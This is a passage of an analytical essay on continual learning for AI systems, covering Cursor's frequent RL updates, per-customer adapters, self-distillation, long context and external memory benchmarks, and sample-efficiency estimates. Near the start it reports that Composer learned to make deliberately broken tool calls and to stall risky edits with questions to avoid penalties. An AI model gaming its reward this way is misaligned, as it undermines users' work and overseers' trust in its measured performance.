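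Each update took one and a half to two hours, including releasing the new weights and collecting data on them. Cursor needed this speed because its method estimates how to improve a model from that model's own actions, not because the model had to keep up with new facts. Once the weights change, earlier records describe a slightly different model. The only way to get more data from the current version, which engineers call "on-policy" data, is to release that version and record what happens.

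Cursor later did something similar with Composer, which carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Each cycle collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns them into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of tests, and releases the result if nothing important has got worse. In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

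These gains are modest, and both reports come from the company selling the product. But they show that a developer can update a widely used model several times a day without breaking it.

They also show what can go wrong. At first, Cursor threw out examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because it was never penalized for them. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed both problems and changed the reward. An office assistant trained on its users' approval could learn similar tricks, and most offices would have nobody watching the statistics as closely.

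Cursor's models learn what programmers in general accept, but not a particular team's preferences, such as a dislike of long functions. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring ways to tailor Composer to specific organizations, but don't report having done so.

### Experience that never reaches the weights

Cursor is an exception. Patel argues that the large laboratories throw away their most valuable data. He estimates that 30–50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to running models for users, and that almost none of that work helps improve the models. Yet a developer can find out what people want from a model, and which mistakes it makes in real organizations, only when it is in use. He compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship and gets more and more classroom exercises instead.

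This is a good criticism of present practice, but not of periodic retraining as a method. If developers are wasting this data, they could improve their models by collecting more of it. Google already uses some, according to TecAdmin, which notes that data from the free version of one of its Gemini 4 models goes toward improving its products. Patel's more serious point is that much of the data wouldn't help a shared model even if developers kept it.

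Some of the data that retraining would need is private. OpenAI doesn't train on data that customers send through its programming interface unless they opt in, according to the independent reference page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A law firm can't let a developer put its clients' secrets into a model that rival firms also use. Lessons from different workplaces can also conflict. If one company wants long, careful reports and another wants three bullet points, a model that averages the two will suit neither.

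A developer can address both problems by training a separate version of the model for each customer. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, the founders of the start-up Engram, explain how they do this for teams within a company. They turn a team's documents and conversations into training data for an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model.

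Adapters are small enough that a developer can store thousands of them and load the right one for each customer. A layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA, a common type of adapter, leaves that grid unchanged and adds the product of two thin grids, for example 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Together, the thin grids contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as the original grid.

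Biderman says a model trained this way can answer some questions in 100 tokens where the best general models would use 100,000 tokens searching through files. He is describing his own product, so this needs independent testing. He also says Engram needs direct access to a model's weights, which is easiest with open models. OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra lists fine-tuning as "not supported". A customer may therefore have to choose between the strongest model available and one it can train on its own business. When a better base model comes out, someone also has to retrain the adapter.

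Per-customer training also gives up the main economic advantage of periodic retraining, which is that ten thousand copies can all use what was learned in one training run. Each customer's adapter has to learn from that customer's data alone.

### Lessons that happen only once

Ordinary training learns little from a single example, so a small amount of data is a serious problem. Patel points out that the online learning systems released so far, such as Cursor Tab, have learned the same thing from millions of users. A human colleague might learn plenty from one working session, but one session isn't enough to train a more capable model. If an editor explains once why a video's opening was dull, that explanation is a few sentences among the billions in the next training run.

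Synapse suggests getting around this by having a language model rewrite a single report as many stories, questions and answers, so that the training data presents the same fact in several ways. This works for facts that are easy to state, but it's less obvious how to write many useful variations on a feeling for pace.

Self-distillation is probably the most promising answer at the moment. It relies on a model's ability to learn quickly within its context window, even though it learns slowly in training. The same model serves as both "teacher" and "student". The teacher has the whole working session in its context, including the editor's explanation, while the student has only the new task. The student attempts the task, and at every token the method compares the probabilities that the two assign to what comes next. Training then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer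 to the teacher's. If this works, the student behaves as though it had the session in its context.

Suppose a company has renamed a database column from "client" to "account". The student assigns "client" a probability of 90% where the column's name belongs in a query. The teacher, which was given the correction, assigns "account" 95%. Their predictions hardly differ on the rest of the query, so most of the adjustment affects the column name, the one thing the session taught.

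Patel sees two advantages over reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Nobody has to build an automatic check for whether the task went well, and the student gets feedback on every token instead of a single score at the end. He also argues that it beats training the model to reproduce the session word for word, since people don't get better at their jobs by memorizing a transcript of every day. Because the student learns from its own attempts, the changes should be small and cause less forgetting. Hou and colleagues likewise report that on-policy methods tend to cause less forgetting.

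If the student makes a mistake early on, everything it writes afterwards follows from that mistake, and the teacher's feedback on the rest is less useful. Patel mentions a possible fix: the teacher rewrites the attempt from the error onwards. A more basic limit is that the student can only learn what the teacher understood. If the model misread the editor's complaint during the session, self-distillation would make the misreading permanent.

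Patel also proposes a more speculative method he calls dreaming. The model would build simulations of the work it has seen and train in them, so that a little real experience provides a lot of practice. This depends on accurate simulations, and he accepts that the world is much harder to simulate than a board game.

### Who gets the credit?

Suppose an AI salesperson wins a contract after three months. It made thousands of choices, and the result doesn't show which ones helped. Cursor mostly avoids this problem with Composer, because users usually respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as tasks get longer, because users will be judging finished work.

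Running many copies of a model can help by gathering data quickly. Suppose that opening a sales call with a question raises the chance of a sale from 50% to 51%. A developer would need roughly 20,000 calls with the question and 20,000 without it to detect a difference that small (at about two standard errors). If 10,000 copies each made one call a day, they would collect enough data in four days. A human salesperson making one call a day would need more than a century.

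Human salespeople form a view of why a call went badly and try something else on the next one. A shared model with data from enough calls could do without that insight, at least for choices that recur often. Statistics don't help with a one-off merger, or in a field that an AI can't rehearse. In such cases, the model or an engineer has to work out why something succeeded, as a person would.

### The cost of testing every version

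A developer should test each new version before release, because training can remove old abilities or create new dangers. Testing a leading general model is a big job. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement, safeguards and the model's use inside the company, most of them with several evaluations. Cursor can fit its tests into a five-hour cycle partly because it mainly needs to check whether Composer has become worse at programming.

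Separate models for each customer would make the problem much larger. If 10,000 customers each had a model that updated overnight, there would be 10,000 new versions to test every morning, and nobody could give each one the testing that GPT-6.2 received.

Developers could run full tests on the shared model and automatic checks on each customer's adapter, and keep the previous version ready in case something goes wrong. Most overnight changes would be small, but they can add up, and the experiments in which training on new tasks weakened safety behavior are a reason to repeat the full tests periodically. Oxford Martin AIGI's concern about systems that learn during deployment applies almost as much to nightly updates as to continuous learning.

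Slow retraining makes models easier to test. With one version every two months, evaluators can study a fixed model, and their findings stay true until the next release. A cautious developer might prefer a model that is 75 days behind to one that nobody has properly tested. However, each week of testing adds a week to *L*, making the model more out of date.

### When does retraining become continual learning?

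As *R* and *L* shrink, periodic retraining becomes harder to distinguish from continual learning. A model that kept the day's events in its context window and trained on them overnight would store them quickly in context and then slowly in its weights, much as the brain stores memories quickly in the hippocampus and then slowly in the neocortex.

Some researchers would already call periodic retraining continual learning. In the classical research setting that Hou and colleagues describe, a model trains on a series of tasks before anyone uses it, and must learn each one without forgetting the others. By that standard, a developer who trains each version from the previous version's weights is doing continual learning, even if the updates are a year apart. A developer who starts from scratch each time is not, though an office worker using both products might be unable to tell them apart.

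The continual learning that Patel pictures for the end of 2027 is also a kind of retraining. An AI works alongside someone for a week, the person gives it a thumbs up, and the base model absorbs what the AI learned, perhaps through self-distillation. This is a cycle with *R* = 7. His disagreement with the defenders of periodic retraining is therefore partly about how often the weights are updated, but much more about what information is used to update them.

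The interval between retrainings matters most where the work changes quickly. No realistic schedule would keep a news desk's assistant up to date without help from its context window. In most office jobs, though, retraining somewhere between nightly and monthly would probably be often enough, if the model learned the right lessons.

A more useful test is to measure how long one correction takes to change the assistant's behavior, and whether the change lasts through several more updates. Suppose a customer tells the assistant once that their reports should begin with the costs. Under today's shared retraining, that correction may never reach the weights, because the developer may not be allowed to use it or may find it too rare to matter. Cursor Tab would fail this test even though it updates every two hours, while a model that updated once a week from one customer's corrections could pass.

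## Could long context and external memory replace continual learning?

Retraining puts lessons into a model's weights, but it is slow and usually changes the model for every customer at once. An AI office assistant could instead keep its weights fixed and store its experience as text, either as a full record of its past work or as a set of notes, which it would read at the start of each task. If this worked over months, the assistant could be better at its job in month six than in month one, even though its weights had not changed.

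### Amodei's two-part case

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that something like this might be enough. His argument has two parts.

The first part is broad training, which gives the model most skills in advance. Amodei recalls that OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and didn't do well on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a wide sample of the internet and began to generalize. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression, though it had never seen the task in that form. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course as developers add more kinds of task. When Patel complains about special training environments for web browsers and Excel, Amodei replies that developers build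 them to teach skills that generalize, not to cover every office program.

In the second part, in-context learning supplies whatever is specific to the job. Amodei compares it to human learning on the job, but calls it "a little weaker and a little short term". He says a million tokens would take him days or weeks to read.

Patel asked when an AI would match a video editor who had worked for him for six months. Amodei imagined an AI editor that would use a computer as a person does. It would watch Patel's earlier interviews, read viewers' comments on them, look through past edits, and question Patel and his staff. This would let it quickly gather what a human editor picks up over months. Amodei thought unreliable computer use was one obstacle to this.

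He said the two parts "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, but he didn't know for sure and said there might be gaps. He was more confident that existing methods would bring in trillions of dollars of revenue. So he rejects the claim that AI needs continual learning to transform the economy, and he doubts, with less confidence, that the first AGI will need it.

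Anthropic is working on continual learning anyway, and Amodei saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two. One approach he mentioned was making the context longer, so he counts extending in-context learning as part of solving continual learning.

In the same month he told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, that leaving out continual learning might be a way to keep AI safe. Millions of copies with fixed weights are in a sense one agent, whose values stay the same while it works. He suggested that countries might even agree not to build systems that learn continually, although he remained skeptical about such treaties.

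That choice exists only if AI is useful enough without continual learning. It would also protect only partially, since months of accumulated text can change a system's behavior even when its weights stay fixed. But people can read a file of notes and delete a bad entry, which they can't easily do with weights.

### How much context is 500 days of work?

Suppose an assistant takes in 30,000 tokens a day, or very roughly 22,000 words of messages, documents and its own output. It would fill a context window of one million tokens in 33 days, and over 500 days it would take in 15 million tokens. The daily figure is reasonable for office work that is mostly text, but video uses far more tokens, so Patel's editor would run out of space much sooner.

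A window of 15 million tokens needs a lot of computer memory. When a language model reads a token, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers from it, a key and a value. When the model processes later tokens, it uses the keys to find which earlier tokens are relevant, then takes information from the matching values. It stores the keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token.

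Take an illustrative model with 80 layers. Each layer has 8 key-value heads, which are parallel sets of keys and values. Each key or value is a list of 128 numbers, and each number takes up 2 bytes. The memory for one token is then

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

or about 0.33 MB, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. For 15 million tokens, the cache takes about 4.9 TB.

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked AI chips, has about 14 TB of fast memory. That could hold the caches of only two such assistants, with some room left for the model. All customers can share one copy of the model's weights, but each assistant needs its own cache. A developer could move an idle assistant's cache to cheaper storage, but would have to load it back before the assistant could work again. In a standard design, the model also reads the whole cache for every token it writes.

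Newer designs need much less memory. The illustrative model already saves some by sharing each key-value head among several parts of a layer. With 64 separate heads per layer instead of 8, the cache would take 39 TB. Designers can also limit most layers to the last few thousand tokens. If 16 of the 80 layers keep the full history, the cache shrinks to about 1 TB, and storing each number in 1 byte halves that. Other designs store a compressed version of the keys and values and expand it when needed.

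Cartridges, one of the methods that Harrington and colleagues tested, compresses text much further. It trains an artificial cache of only 2,048 tokens to stand in for a large body of text, which in one of their tests was about 37 million tokens long. At 0.33 MB a token, such a cache would take up less than 1 GB, but at a compression ratio of about 18,000 to 1 it must lose nearly all of the detail.

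Longer context windows may face harder problems than memory. Patel told Amodei that context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023, then stayed roughly there for two years, and that people notice models getting worse at very long contexts. Amodei replied that extending context is an engineering problem, not a research problem. He thinks the loss of quality may come from training models on short contexts and then running them on long ones, which developers can fix by training on longer contexts. He admitted that he no longer follows the technical details.

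Another approach is to keep the context window small and manage what goes into it. *Context Language Models* (2026) describes agents that worked on long coding and research tasks within a budget of 32,000 tokens. On one set of coding tasks they scored 73.7%, compared with 67.0% for the common method of summarizing old context, and they used slightly less computing power. But the tasks lasted at most about a day, so the result is only weak evidence of whether such agents could remember a client's preferences for six months.

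### Notes, retrieval and skill files

Developers can also store experience outside the model and retrieve only what a task needs. Hou and colleagues describe this as learning shifting from the weights to the "harness", the software around the model. Agents that could once only look things up can now also write to memory, and they build their own libraries of skills where they once had fixed sets of tools.

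The simplest external memory is a file of notes that the assistant reads at the start of each session. Once the notes are too long for that, the assistant needs retrieval. Software turns each note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the new request, and gives the model the notes that match most closely. A skill file holds instructions for one kind of task, such as laying out a monthly report, and the assistant opens it only for that task.

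Retrieval can miss an important note that doesn't resemble the request. For example, a note that the finance director hates bullet points may not look relevant to "summarize Tuesday's meeting". The ImprintBench tests in *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* include cases like this, drawn from news, changes to programming tools, and people's changing preferences. Both retrieval-based methods and methods that trained the model's weights failed systematically.

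Some kind of memory still seems to help. *SCLATE* (2026) compares ten combinations of agent software and memory across ten models. Every combination with memory did better than the same software without it. But special memory systems were less reliably better than the plain notes and skills the agent software already had, and in 11 of 50 comparisons they made results worse.

Stored lessons can also interfere with each other. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a series of code repairs of several recurring kinds. The agents wrote skills from experience and kept those that passed tests. When all tasks shared one memory, a skill from one kind of repair could damage another, which looks a lot like forgetting, although no weights changed. Over 27 runs, agents with a separate memory for each kind of task scored on average 0.063 higher,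 on a scale up to 1, than agents with a shared memory, but only 0.055 higher than an agent that never updated its memory. The shared memory therefore did slightly worse than learning nothing.

The fix was easier than it usually is for model weights, because the skills were in separate files and the software only had to open the right ones. But real tasks don't always come with a label identifying the right file.

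Developers are improving external memory in other ways. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes how to train agents with reinforcement learning to use files as memory. One practice environment is a shopping task with six sessions, and the software erases the record of each session before the next begins. Later purchases depend on the customer's earlier requests, so an agent that takes poor notes buys the wrong thing. Developers can train note-taking in advance, as Amodei's argument requires.

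OpenAI introduced a feature with GPT-6 Astra aimed at the lossy summaries that Patel complained about. The model can look up requirements and test results in earlier messages even when its notes didn't mention them, so a bad summary leads to extra searching but not to lost information. This only works if the model detects that something may be missing.

### Why programming is a favorable case

Amodei's best evidence came from programming. He said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code themselves, and that users rarely complained that Claude lacked a year's familiarity with their code.

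Patel replied that programmers have the codebase, an external memory that most workers lack. It records how the product works and often why someone built it that way. Tests show within minutes whether a change has broken something. Amodei accepted this description but argued that if a model can read the codebase and learn in one session what takes a new employee six months, then context did replace learning on the job, at least in this case.

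Both of them seem right, but it is unclear how many other jobs are like programming or could become so. A firm could turn some of what its employees know into text that a model can read by recording meetings, keeping every draft, and writing down the reasons for its decisions. Many firms will have a reason to do this once the models are good enough, although it takes time and employees may not want everything recorded.

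Patel also mentioned a 2025 study of experienced developers who worked on code they knew well. They felt faster with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. The slowdown might mean that they knew things the code didn't show. But the tools in the study are now well out of date, and Amodei said the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable. He put the overall speed-up there at 15–20% in early 2026, though he was describing his own company's product.

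### An experiment with eight ways of learning

Harrington and colleagues directly compared learning in context with learning in the weights. They tested eight ways of updating one small model, Qwen3-8B (about 8 billion weights), on the same series of tasks.

- *GEPA* rewrites the model's instructions, tests the new versions and keeps the best.
- *ACE* keeps a "playbook" of lessons, adding and removing entries.
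- *SFT* trains the weights on correct answers.
- *SDFT* does the same, but uses the model from the previous stage as a teacher, which holds the new version close to its old behavior.
- *GRPO* is reinforcement learning that strengthens whichever of several attempts at a question beat their average.
- *SDPO* trains on pairs of the model's own better and worse answers.
- *Cartridges* trains the short artificial cache and leaves the weights alone.
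- *In-place TTT* changes some weights temporarily while the model reads an input, then resets them.

The researchers measured forgetting with backward transfer. It resembles the measure from Guo and colleagues, but it subtracts the score just after training on each task, rather than the best score ever reached, from the final score, so losses are negative. Suppose a model scores 60 on tool use just after learning it and 55 at the end, and 50 on finance just after learning it and 20 at the end. The differences are −5 and −30, so backward transfer is their average, −17.5. Forward transfer measures whether earlier training helps with later tasks by comparing the score on each task just before training on it with the untrained model's score.

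In the first test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA learned finance quickly, raising accuracy by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain had disappeared after the biology stage. ACE showed the same pattern but was slightly more stable. Only SDFT finished at or above the untrained model's score on all three tasks. The two compression methods forgot less than the prompt-based ones but learned little.

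This counts against relying on prompts alone, but part of the loss came from the experiment's design. GEPA edited one set of instructions from stage to stage and never went back to earlier examples. A company could keep its finance and biology instructions in separate files, as Cheng and colleagues did with skills. The scoring also gave zero for a right answer in the wrong format, and each task had its own format. Instructions tuned for biology answers might therefore ruin a finance score even if the model could still do the calculation.

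For the second test, Harrington and colleagues compared copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and picked out facts that had changed between one copy and the next, along with 50 that stayed the same. A good learner should update the changed facts and leave the others alone. GEPA did best on the changed facts, reaching a score of 0.24 by the last month, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, or about three questions out of 50. GRPO made smaller gains without that loss. SDFT, the best method in the first test, did badly, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

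The damage looks less serious in a cleaner version of this test. Many of the Wikipedia changes were only new formatting or reordered lists. After the researchers filtered these out and gave credit for partly correct answers, SDFT no longer lost any unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the changed ones. GRPO and SDPO scored about 0.22 on the changed facts in the final month, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

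In the third test, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their share prices would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on reports from 2015 to 2020 in order. The prompt-based methods got worse at predicting later years, while SDFT's accuracy rose to about 62%. Share prices are close to unpredictable, and there were only 50 test reports for each year. Random guessing would get at least 62% right on 50 reports about 6% of the time, so I wouldn't put much weight on this result.

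In the last test, agents carried out linked steps in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it, and applying it to a message. A playbook raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The smaller Qwen3-8B couldn't complete any until the researchers trained it on a stronger model's successful attempts, after which it completed 40%. A large context window evidently isn't enough by itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which has a window of a million tokens, completed 7% of the three-step chains, while DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 30% with a window of 128,000.

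Harrington and colleagues conclude that no single method suits every kind of change, and that prompts alone usually aren't enough. They caution that larger models, or models that reason before answering, might behave differently. This seriously limits what the experiment shows about AGI. Small models are worse at following long instructions and learning from examples in context, so the experiment probably understates what a leading model could do with a good playbook. It is stronger evidence that different kinds of change call for different kinds of learning than that prompts alone usually fall short.

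### Do leading agents improve with experience?

Benchmarks from 2026 test larger models. Researchers need to design the tasks carefully to measure learning, because an agent that does well on the fortieth task may have been good at it from the start.

*AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tests memory systems on two kinds of task series, covering programming, research and reasoning about language. In the controlled series, later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or working methods from earlier ones. In the uncontrolled series, earlier work may not be useful. To find out which parts of a memory system matter, the paper also introduces MemProbe, which stores past interactions, insights and skills, and filters out unreliable experiences. The controlled series separated good memory designs from bad ones more clearly than the uncontrolled series, which barely separated them.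 A good score on an ordinary set of tasks is therefore weak evidence that a memory system can learn.

Each series of tasks in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains something hidden that an agent can learn. For example, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database that has obscure column names and stores some prices in cents and others in dollars. The agent may use up to 15 exploratory queries on each question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The benchmark's other five areas are programming, radio monitoring, disease outbreaks, sales forecasts and poker.

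The researchers run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem. The normalized gain is

(reward with experience − reward without) ÷ (maximum reward − reward without).

If an agent saves 40% of its queries without experience and 55% with it, out of a maximum of 100%, its gain is the 15-point improvement divided by the 60 points that were possible, or 25%. A model that learns nothing from experience scores zero on this measure, even if it is strong without it.

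| Memory | Model | Normalized gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0 (retrieval) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Full history in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
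| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | $13.30 |
| ACE playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| Full history in context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | $15.20 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history in context works better than special memory systems. This holds for most comparisons that use the same model, but Mem0 matched the full history with GPT-5.4, and the notepad did slightly better than the full history with Gemini. The margins of error, between about 3 and 9 points, make several of these differences uncertain. Each series had only tens of problems, which are easy to keep in context, but six months of work would overflow any ordinary context window.

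The best system captured about a quarter of the possible improvement. Even a perfect learner might fall well short of 100%, because it would need some queries to find out how the database works. But agents also often held on to early mistakes despite feedback that they were wrong, or gave too much weight to the latest problems. Opus 4.7 gained less than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, so a stronger model isn't necessarily a better learner.

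These results are already somewhat old. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lead the 12 systems on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, but the company's leaderboards for other tests already include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The 25% figure therefore applies to models from the first half of 2026. More tests are on the way, including *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), in which agents carry experience from one machine learning research project to the next.

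*EdgeBench*, from ByteDance's Seed research group, has results for slightly newer models. *EdgeBench* (2026) followed agents for 12 hours on each of 134 tasks. Average performance after *t* hours closely fitted the curve

*S*(*t*) = *S*max ÷ (1 + (*t*mid/*t*)^β),

where *S*max is the level the curve approaches and *t*mid is the time it takes to get halfway there. For Claude Opus 4.8, the fitted values are 0.55, 0.8 hours and β = 0.93. The curve gives about 30% after one hour and 51% after twelve, and another twelve hours would add only about 2 points. The model clearly improves within a long session, but most of the improvement comes early. Some of it must also come from having more time to work on the task, which isn't the same as learning something that would help with the next one.

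### What can be written down

The top system in Continual Learning Bench learned some things much more easily than others, gaining most in radio monitoring and sales forecasting. In radio monitoring, transmitters go silent for long periods, so the agent has to keep a list of channels it has seen before, which takes only simple note-taking. It gained very little at poker, where it had to work out how its opponents played, or in the studies of disease, where misleading correlations hid the real pattern. It also gained little in programming, perhaps because it could read what it needed from the code each time, as Amodei's argument suggests, or perhaps because it failed to learn something useful.

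External memory works well for lessons that fit in a sentence, such as a deadline, and a model can use them right away without training. The remaining difficulties are noticing what to record, finding it again, and deleting it when it is no longer true.

Taste is harder to write down as a rule, but a model can also learn it from examples. Patel's editors might not be able to explain when an interview becomes boring, but their past cuts provide hundreds of examples. A model with all of those edits in its context might pick up the pattern, as GPT-2 did with house prices. Long context could therefore replace more on-the-job learning than written instructions can. For video, this would require a very large context window and a model that uses it well.

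Practice seems to matter more for skills that a worker can't perform well just by having the right information. Playing the saxophone, Patel's example, is one such skill, and poker may be another. Qwen3-8B had every earlier step of its email tasks in its context and still failed until training changed its weights. A stronger model might have managed without that training because it would already have had the skill. Amodei is betting that training can cover enough skills in advance to leave only facts and examples to learn on the job. The first round of Continual Learning Bench can't settle whether he is right, because none of the systems tested changed their weights, and nobody knows whether practice would have made them better at poker.

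## Does AGI need human-level sample efficiency?

People who take up poker usually get better within a few evenings, whereas developers may have a language model attempt the same task hundreds or thousands of times to improve at it. How much this difference matters for AGI depends on which kind of learning one measures, because models learn in two very different ways.

Sample efficiency during training is how little data a developer needs to put a skill into the weights. Within a session, it is how little a finished model needs to be shown before it can do something new with its weights fixed. Today's models are very inefficient during training but fairly efficient within a session. For example, a model that needed millions of programs to learn to code can pick up a company's naming rules from one file.

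A footnote to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives a rough idea of why. Meta trained Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion 16-bit weights, on 15 trillion tokens. That is about 0.075 bits of weight per training token. During a session, the model's key-value cache grows by about 320 kilobytes per token, about 35 million times as much. The model can keep one example in great detail during a session but keeps almost nothing of it in training, though storing something isn't the same as learning from it.

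### How large is the gap in training?

Patel's June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. (Sixteen waking hours a day for 18 years gives 210 million.) He estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, close to a million times as much.

A million is the upper end of that range. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times as much as 200 million, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times as much. The gap reaches a million only at 200 trillion. Converting a person's words to tokens would shrink the gap by about a quarter, since a token is usually shorter than a word, but that is a small change compared with the width of the range.

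A bigger problem is that the model and the person haven't learned the same things, while sample efficiency compares how much data two learners need to reach the same level. A leading model has learned dozens of languages and a good deal of law, medicine and programming, which no 18-year-old has. Its total training data therefore exaggerates how inefficiently it learned any one of them.

Patel also compares people and AI on roughly the same skill. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if all 16 years of earlier life count as training, he says, Waymo and Tesla have needed a thousand to ten thousand times as much data. People can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, but AI still can't do complex, open-ended work with one after millions of hours of recorded demonstrations. These loose estimates suggest that the gap is real but perhaps smaller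 than the totals imply.

Even after broad training, models need more examples than people do to learn a new skill. Patel says developers still need hundreds of human experts to write examples and marking schemes for each new professional skill. A student might do a textbook problem only once or twice, and someone who already knows how to program can learn another programming language without hundreds of teachers.

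### Evolution and the senses

One explanation for why people need less data than models is that people don't start from nothing. Evolution had billions of years to shape the brain, so perhaps pretraining only gives a model the equivalent of what people are born with.

Patel replies that the human genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, with only 1–2% of it coding for proteins, while leading models take up terabytes. The genome is even smaller than he says. It has about three billion letters, each one of four kinds, so each letter takes two bits and the whole genome fits into roughly 750 megabytes. A model with 5 trillion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 10 terabytes, more than 13,000 times as much.

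This rules out the idea that people inherit something like a set of pretrained weights, but evolution could still be the reason people learn so quickly, because a short program can be very hard to find. Patel thinks evolution probably found good settings for learning and good loss functions, which define what a brain learns to improve, while the learning itself happens within a lifetime. If so, researchers need to find a method that fits into 750 megabytes, rather than repeat evolution's work token by token. Nobody knows how hard such a method is to find.

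Another explanation is that Patel's count leaves out most of what people take in. He estimates that with sight, sound and the other senses included, a person has received tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. That makes a large difference:

| Model's training data | Times 200 million words | Times 10 billion sensory tokens | Times 100 billion sensory tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion tokens | 50,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
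| 100 trillion tokens | 500,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 200 trillion tokens | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |

Patel doesn't think the sensory data explains much, since people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading may also take in far fewer than 200 million words.

This shows that general intelligence doesn't depend on any one sense, but it is weaker evidence that sensory data as a whole is unimportant. A blind child still hears, touches and moves around, and a deaf child still sees, so each may get enough from the remaining senses to learn what objects and people are like. The gap for general understanding probably lies between the values in the table's columns, the smallest of which is 100.

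### Would a bigger model need less data?

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Patel estimates that leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters, or weights. Larger models learn more from each token, so perhaps developers could reach human efficiency by making models 20 or 100 times bigger.

A formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced, gives a way to check. It predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text:

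*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data.

Training takes computing power of about 6*ND*, so on a fixed budget a bigger model gets fewer tokens. Start from the best split and make the model 1% bigger and the dataset 1% smaller. The size term falls by about *a*% and the data term rises by about *b*%. At the best split these changes cancel out, or there would be something to gain by moving. So

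*a* × *A*/*N*^*a* = *b* × *B*/*D*^*b*.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the same condition with calculus. Under this condition, the size term is *b*/*a* times the data term, so their sum is (1 + *b*/*a*) × *B*/*D*^*b*.

Now give the model unlimited parameters. The size term disappears, and the developer can cut the data until the data term alone is as large as both terms were before. If *D*′ is the reduced amount of data,

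*B*/*D*′^*b* = (1 + *b*/*a*) × *B*/*D*^*b*,

and therefore

*D*/*D*′ = (1 + *b*/*a*)^(1/*b*).

The answer does not depend on the constants *A* and *B* or on the size of the original model. With the published exponents, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives as *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28, it is 1.82 to the power 3.57, or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to 10.

A model of infinite size would therefore need 8.5 times less data, which shrinks a 50,000-fold gap to about 5,900-fold. A model 20 times bigger, with as many parameters as the brain has synapses, would need only about 4.5 times less. Other plausible exponents don't change this result much. In Chinchilla-style fits, *a* and *b* are usually nearly equal. The saving is then 2^(1/*b*), so a 50,000-fold saving would require *b* to be about 0.064, less than a quarter of the published value.

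### How far to trust the formula

The result applies to a model that starts from the best split. Developers often train a smaller model on much more data, because small models are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) mentions models trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, while the usual advice is about 20. For a model trained on 100 times the best amount of data for its size, the formula implies that unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 140, which is much more than 8.5 but still far below 50,000.

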